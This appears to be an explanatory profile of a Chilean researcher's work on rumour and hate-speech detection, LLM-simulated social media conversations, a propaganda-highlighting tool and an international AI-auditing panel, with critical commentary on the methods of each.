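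### Moving rumour detection from English to Spanish

There are far more labelled rumours in English than in Spanish. In *Cross-Lingual Cross-Domain Transfer Learning for Rumor Detection*, Providel, Mendoza and Solar (2025) tried to make up for this with transfer learning, training a model on one language, subject or task and using it on another. They expected two related tasks to help, bot detection and stance classification, which is deciding whether a reply supports, denies, questions or merely comments on a claim.

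They had one English dataset for stance and two for bots, in English and Spanish. They trained mBERT on one, two or all three datasets in every possible order, which gave 15 versions (3 with one dataset, 6 with two and 6 with three). They added the original mBERT and tried five ways of extracting numbers from each model, giving 80 settings. A second network then processed each rumour and its replies in chronological order and classified the rumour as true or false.

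The researchers first trained this network on 188 true and 180 false English rumours from Twitter16. It showed signs of learning in 55 of the 80 settings, and the best setting reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.945. The researchers then moved to Spanish, using 129 true and 113 false claims from the Chilean fact-checking data that Mendoza and colleagues had published in 2023.

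Without any training on Spanish rumours, only 4 of the 55 settings scored above 0.5. The best reached 0.667 in a test on 45% of the data, or about 109 claims. If 55 programs had guessed independently on that many claims, the best would typically have got about 61% right, so 0.667 is weak evidence that the earlier training carried over to Spanish rumours. After further training on the older 70% of the Spanish claims, the best setting scored 0.783 on the newest 30%.

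This last figure is more convincing, because Providel and colleagues split the Spanish data by date, but it is probably still too high. They trained each English model for 1,000 rounds, checked it on the test set after every round, and reported the best scores. They also checked the Spanish models on their test set after every round. Some of the best scores will therefore have been lucky. The usual remedy is to choose the model on a separate validation set and use the test set once. The English score may be too high for another reason as well. It comes from the dataset on which Mu and colleagues found such a large drop, and Providel and colleagues do not describe splitting that dataset by date. But their network also uses the replies, so it may not fail in the same way as a model that uses only the post.

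It is also unclear how much the related tasks helped. The best setting beat the strongest version without them by about 2%, or one or two more correct answers on about 73 test claims. The best training order differed between the languages, with bot detection early in the best English settings and stance first in the best Spanish one. Because the differences in performance are so small, the order may not matter at all.

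The method is based on the idea that rumours spread in much the same way in different countries. Providel and colleagues argue that there is no evidence to the contrary and that reply patterns look similar in English and Spanish, but their results suggest that a model still needs local examples to work. The increase from 0.667 to 0.783 came from about 170 Chilean claims, so labelling a few hundred others might help more than adding another English task.

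Other researchers have used large language models to supply the missing labels. *Cross-domain Rumor Detection via Test-Time Adaptation and Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which these models label examples from the new subject and the rumour detector adapts to those labels. This would reduce the need for local fact-checkers, but the detector could learn the language model's mistakes.

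### Helping human moderators

Software can also help a person decide. In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) tested this on hate speech, where moderators often have the final say on doubtful posts. They used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to tag words that expressed hostile intent, such as a threat or an insult, or that mentioned a social group. A smaller model learned to add these tags to new posts, and a classifier called HateBERT learned to detect hate speech from the tagged text.

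The intent tags helped the classifier. In one case where it was trained on one dataset and tested on another, its F1 score rose from 51.7 without the tags to 73.0 with them. The version with intent tags performed best in eight of nine combinations of training and test data. Group tags helped much less and sometimes made the classifier worse, probably because most mentions of a group are not hateful.

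The researchers then recruited 100 moderators, who each judged about 63 posts. They compared seven settings, including random highlights and random confidence scores as controls:

| What moderators saw | Their accuracy | Seconds per post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 67% | 27 |
| Intent highlighted | 79% | 33 |
| Random words highlighted (control for intent) | 66% | 38 |
| Groups highlighted | 68% | 34 |
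| Random words highlighted (control for groups) | 64% | 40 |
| The classifier's confidence | 71% | 32 |
| A random confidence score | 67% | 34 |

With intent highlighted, moderators were right 12 percentage points more often than with plain text. They also beat the classifier, which was right 70% of the time, by 9 percentage points, which the researchers report as a relative lead of 12.9%. Random highlights, which served as a control, made people slower without making them more accurate, so highlighting alone did not explain the improvement.

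The experiment doesn't show how the tags helped. They may have helped moderators understand the posts, or moderators may have treated any tag as a sign of hate speech, since an intent tag such as "threat" nearly gives the answer. To find out, the researchers would need to compare accuracy on posts with correct and incorrect tags. A moderator who simply follows the tags will repeat the software's errors. There is reason for concern, because moderators rated the real confidence scores and the random ones almost equally (3.08 and 3.12 out of 5).

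The posts were also ones on which at least four of five senior moderators had agreed, so the results may not hold for more disputed cases. They all came from one English dataset. Moderators took about six seconds longer per post with highlighted words than with plain text, or 23% more time, which is a lot for a platform with millions of posts to review.

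## Generative AI, propaganda and his public positions

At least six of the journal articles Mendoza published in 2025 test or use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Five concern medical exams and education. The sixth is about conversations on social media, which he had studied before, but in this study software writes the messages. He is also leading work on a tool that marks propaganda in text, and he helped run an international panel on how to audit AI systems.

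### Simulated conversations

Jeon, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating conversations on social media with generative agent-based models*, introduced network-simulator, a program that produces artificial conversations in two stages:

1. An agent-based model, which simulates many actors following set rules, lays out the conversation. It determines who interacts with whom, what type of interaction they have, and each agent's stance on the topic.
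2. The program turns this plan into prompts, or written instructions, and a language model writes the messages.

In a hypothetical example, the first stage has Ana post that the city will cut off the water and Bruno reply that he rejects the claim. The program would then prompt the language model to write a reply rejecting Ana's claim. The model would generate Bruno's wording, but the first stage would already have determined whether he replies and what he thinks.

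This lets researchers change one setting while keeping the others fixed. But because the plan comes before the text, a well-worded message cannot persuade Bruno or attract extra replies. The simulator therefore cannot show which messages persuade people, or why some spread further than others.

The researchers compared the simulated conversations with human ones, using stylistic and model-based measures. They concluded that the system could imitate human conversations in several respects, but found differences in how predictable the text was.

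A common measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model reads a text of N words and gives each word w_i a probability based on the words before it:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i ln p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}))

Predictable text has low perplexity. The score is 2 if the model gives every word a probability of 1/2, and 10 if it gives every word a probability of 1/10. A gap between people and software is expected, because people make typos, use private jokes and change the subject. But the gap matters when training a rumour detector on simulated conversations, because the detector might learn patterns in the language model's writing that don't help with real users.

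Jeon and colleagues also found that conversations about content framed as false had more negative sentiment overall than conversations about content framed as true. The language model may have learned from human writing that people sound angrier about false stories, or it may write more negatively whenever a prompt presents a story as false, regardless of how people react. If more agents rejected the false stories, their planned stances would also explain some of the negative tone.

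Mendoza's earlier data from real users are mixed. False rumours drew doubt after the 2010 earthquake, which fits the simulation, but in the 2011 credibility study negative words were associated with news that raters believed. Neither study tests this directly, because people can deny a rumour politely and raters can believe false news. A better test would be to simulate conversations about the claims that Chilean fact-checkers rated between 2019 and 2021, and compare the tone of those conversations with that of the real replies, which Mendoza's group already has.

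### What a simulation can show about people

Other researchers have had similar trouble making artificial users realistic. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2025) gave their agents profiles based on real conversations about Italy's 2022 election. The agents' posts were coherent but less varied than human ones. This is a serious limitation for propaganda research, where a few unusually hostile or active accounts may matter more than the average user.

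Such simulations are hard to check. The review *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* reports that many studies ask people whether they can tell artificial conversations from real ones, while others calculate how similar the texts are or use perplexity to measure fluency. These methods test the writing, so a simulated crowd could pass all of them and still react to a tax rise or a false rumour in ways no real crowd would.

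Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, argue that researchers should measure a simulation's realism in the same setting for which they fitted it. By that standard, success with English-speaking users in an ordinary week would be weak evidence that a simulation could reproduce the behavior of Chileans, or of any users during an election. More recently, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, reported some success at predicting how people react on social media, using language models instructed to play particular people. Simulated users may therefore provide some information about real ones, but modest predictive success is a poor basis for forecasting a campaign's outcome.

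For now, a simulator like Mendoza's is probably most useful for generating hypotheses and for testing software before using it on real conversations. X and Meta have cut off much of the data that his earlier studies used, which makes simulation more appealing but also makes it harder to check whether a simulation is right.

### How the propaganda tool works

Mendoza's propaganda project deals with real posts. He leads it with Marcelo Santos, a communications researcher at Universidad Diego Portales, and two doctoral students at Universidad Católica, Miguel Fernández and Carlos Muñoz. Universidad Católica's School of Engineering describes the project in *An online tool to unmask propaganda on social media* and in an October 2025 infographic, *Detectar propaganda en redes sociales con Inteligencia Artificial*.

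The team targets *covert propaganda*, which is coordinated messaging meant to manipulate opinion while hiding its purpose and authorship, often disguised as news. A user would paste in a text, and the tool would highlight each passage of propaganda and name its technique. It covers twenty techniques, including appeals to fear, discrediting an opponent and oversimplification.

The team started with news and with comments from Instagram and Facebook, all already labeled for propaganda techniques. Most of this material was in English, and some techniques appeared much more often than others. A program trained on such data tends to learn the common techniques well and miss the rare ones. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT translate texts into Spanish and write paraphrases to add variety, and people checked all the output before training. The hardest part was writing the instruction to ChatGPT.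 The team decided in advance what a good result looked like, then reworded the instruction until ChatGPT produced it.

Fernández, Mendoza and four co-authors had entered a system that also used paraphrasing and machine translation in DIPROMATS 2024, a competition in detecting propaganda.

The School of Engineering gives no accuracy figure for the tool. Its accuracy is harder to measure than a yes-or-no classifier's because it also has to highlight the right words. One of the infographic's examples is "We must stop those refugees, because they are terrorists". Suppose an expert marks only the last four words and the tool highlights all nine. Counted by words, its recall is 100% but its precision is only 44%. The tool could also highlight the right words but name the wrong technique. A useful evaluation would report both kinds of error for each of the twenty techniques, since the tool could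 score well on average while failing completely on the rare ones.

The paraphrases could also make a test too easy, as duplicates very probably did in one of the 2011 Twitter tests. Keeping all versions of a text, including translations, together in either the training data or the test data would prevent this. Testing the tool on posts that Chileans wrote would be better still, because translated examples still refer to American politics. Another example in the infographic is about Donald Trump and the price of gas.

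### Persuasion without deception

That example also shows why finding propaganda is different from finding false content. It states that Trump has been in office for a month and that the price of gas has shot up. Both statements could be true, and if they are, a fact-checker who checked only them would find nothing wrong. The infographic appears to use the example to illustrate oversimplification, since a reader may conclude that Trump caused the increase. According to the UC School of Engineering, the angle or the language can turn true information into covert propaganda.

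A bigger problem for the tool is that honest people use the same techniques. Twitter users who warned in 2010 that a tsunami had hit Iloca and Duao gave people a reason to be afraid, and they were right. A doctor who urges vaccination may simplify, and a candidate may discredit an opponent by accurately reporting a conviction for fraud. The wording alone does not show whether the writer is hiding anything, who paid for the message, or whether other accounts are posting it on instructions. Yet the team's definition of covert propaganda includes hidden authorship and coordination. The tool can find persuasive techniques in a text, and it would be more accurate to call them that on the screen.

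Mendoza says he wants to open the tool to the public because exposing manipulation will help "keep democratic debate rooted in reason instead of misleading tactics". The School of Engineering says the aim is to make hidden influence visible without censoring anything or deciding for readers. The team plans to make the tool free and release the models as open source, and expects them to be especially useful to journalists, fact-checkers and organisations that monitor social media. The public version was still a goal when the School described the project.

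Mendoza's hate-speech experiment offers some evidence that highlighting helps, since moderators judged posts more accurately when the software highlighted hostile intent. But they were looking for one kind of content, and there was a right answer to find. Readers of political news have a different task and could react to the highlights by distrusting everything. Suppose they believe 70% of true posts and 40% of misleading ones without highlights, but 50% and 20% with them. They have become more sceptical, which is what the School says the project should achieve, but they are no better at distinguishing true posts from misleading ones, because the gap is still 30 points. An experiment would need to include plenty of true posts to detect this.

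Releasing the tool publicly also helps propagandists, who could reword a draft until the tool no longer highlights anything. On balance, release still seems justified, because outsiders could then find the tool's errors, and a well-funded campaign could probably build something similar anyway.

### Whether propaganda is contagious

The team is also studying whether people who read propaganda copy its techniques, for instance by answering a post that appeals to fear with fearful comments. The researchers sort accounts by posting history and tone into four profiles: "haters", who use abusive language; hyperpartisans, who openly support a party or cause; neutral users, who stay respectful whatever their opinion; and social bots. One account can fit several profiles. If many comments repeat the same technique, and most come from bots or hyperpartisans, the team treats this as a sign of a coordinated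 campaign.

Contagion is hard to separate from the subject of a post. In the invented figures below, the technique in a post has no effect at all on the comments:

| Subject | Posts with a fear appeal | Posts without | Comments that use fear, in either case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime | 80 | 20 | 40% |
| Pensions | 20 | 80 | 10% |

If every post gets the same number of comments, fear appears in 34% of the comments on posts that use it (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%) and in 16% of the comments on the others. This difference arises only because crime posts use fear more often and crime itself frightens people, but it looks like contagion. Comparing posts about the same event would remove much of the problem, but not all of it, because people who are already fearful may choose to read frightening posts.

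Apparent coordination also needs careful interpretation, because hyperpartisans read the same outlets and repeat the same arguments without anyone organising them. Bots are better evidence of coordination, but Mendoza's bot detector was trained on Twitter accounts, and the new work covers other platforms.

In late 2025 the team was applying both parts of the project to material published before Chile's presidential election, including content from Meta's platforms, articles in the national press and the comments below them. The researchers hoped to improve the models and learn how campaigns operate. Such a study could show which techniques were common and who repeated them but, like the 2021 bot study, not whether anyone voted differently.

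### Public statements on AI-made content

The School of Engineering published the project's strongest public warning about generative AI in an October 2025 infographic. It described tools like ChatGPT as a possible risk to democracy as a whole, because they greatly increase the number of messages and their text is indistinguishable from human writing. It added that fact-checkers already cannot keep up. The wording is the School's, and Mendoza is quoted directly only about opening the tool.

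The claim that they can't be told apart is too strong if it includes statistical tests. A month later, Jeon and colleagues reported that simulated and human conversations differed in predictability. But the readers a campaign wants to reach may well not notice such a difference in a short post.

Mendoza does not appear to have made any public statement of his own on AI regulation or on wider risks from AI.

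### The panel on AI auditing

He has, however, been vice chair of the Scientific Panel on Global Standards for AI Audits, which made recommendations on overseeing AI. An AI audit is a structured examination of whether a system does what its developer claims and what harm it may cause. The panel was part of the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland. The audit panel had 16 experts from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities, and Wendy Hui Kyong Chun of Simon Fraser University in Canada chaired it.

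The panel first published a literature review, which IPIE (2024) announced that August. A company's own auditors usually get more access to its data than outsiders do, but the company may keep their findings to itself. Most audits take place in North America and Europe and look for effects there. The panel wanted a common set of protocols that countries could adapt, and said that audits should stay flexible.

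The panel's full report, IPIE's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework*, followed in February 2025. The report criticises current audits because they rarely involve independent auditors, provide enough evidence or consider global effects. A notice with the same title from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes a further criticism, that audits still neglect insecure work and Indigenous data sovereignty, meaning Indigenous peoples' control over data about them.

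The press release that launched the framework, IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the panel's main recommendations:

- Auditors should be independent, and qualified to judge social and environmental risks as well as technical ones.
- They should have full access to models, data and documentation.
- Audits should take account of different cultures and conditions, especially in the Global South.
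- The findings should be public, so that affected communities can respond.

The panel also wants audits to cover the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals in the hardware to developing the models. Chun compared AI companies with oil and tobacco companies, whose own compliance checks had not been enough to protect the public.

For Mendoza's propaganda tool, for example, this would mean letting outsiders test it with access to the training texts and the paraphrases. They would check how it handles Chilean slang and Mapuche politics as well as translated American news, and publish the errors. Releasing the models as open source would provide part of that access. Commercial developers would find this much harder because their models and data are trade secrets.

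### The objection to standards without a board

Eight months before IPIE launched its framework, Manheim, Martin and colleagues argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that creating audit standards alone is "actively harmful". In their view, different groups publish conflicting standards, which developers ignore and which soon go out of date. Audits may then become "safety washing", making a company look responsible without making it any safer.

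Manheim and colleagues use ChatGPT to show how quickly audit standards become outdated. In less than a year, it moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and create images, so a standard written for its first version would have missed the later risks. People also find new uses for a model after its release. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. They write that no internal audit had tested for this.

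They propose a permanent board to write and revise the standards, as accounting and nuclear energy already have. It would assess how a company develops its systems and how seriously its staff take safety, as well as the finished model. They point out that financial auditors get extensive access to a company's records without publishing its secrets, which is one answer to the problem of commercial confidentiality. They also warn that industry can capture a standards body and that inconsistent national rules can hurt poorer countries most.

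The panel agrees with much of this. Both groups want independent auditors, a say for affected people and scrutiny of more than the finished product. The panel's four recommendations should also stay useful longer than a list of technical tests, since an auditor's independence still matters when a model gains a new ability. But they do not specify what an auditor should test for, and whoever turns them into a checklist will face the problem that Manheim and colleagues describe. IPIE's press release does not name a body that would keep such a checklist current or make an unwilling developer hand over its data.
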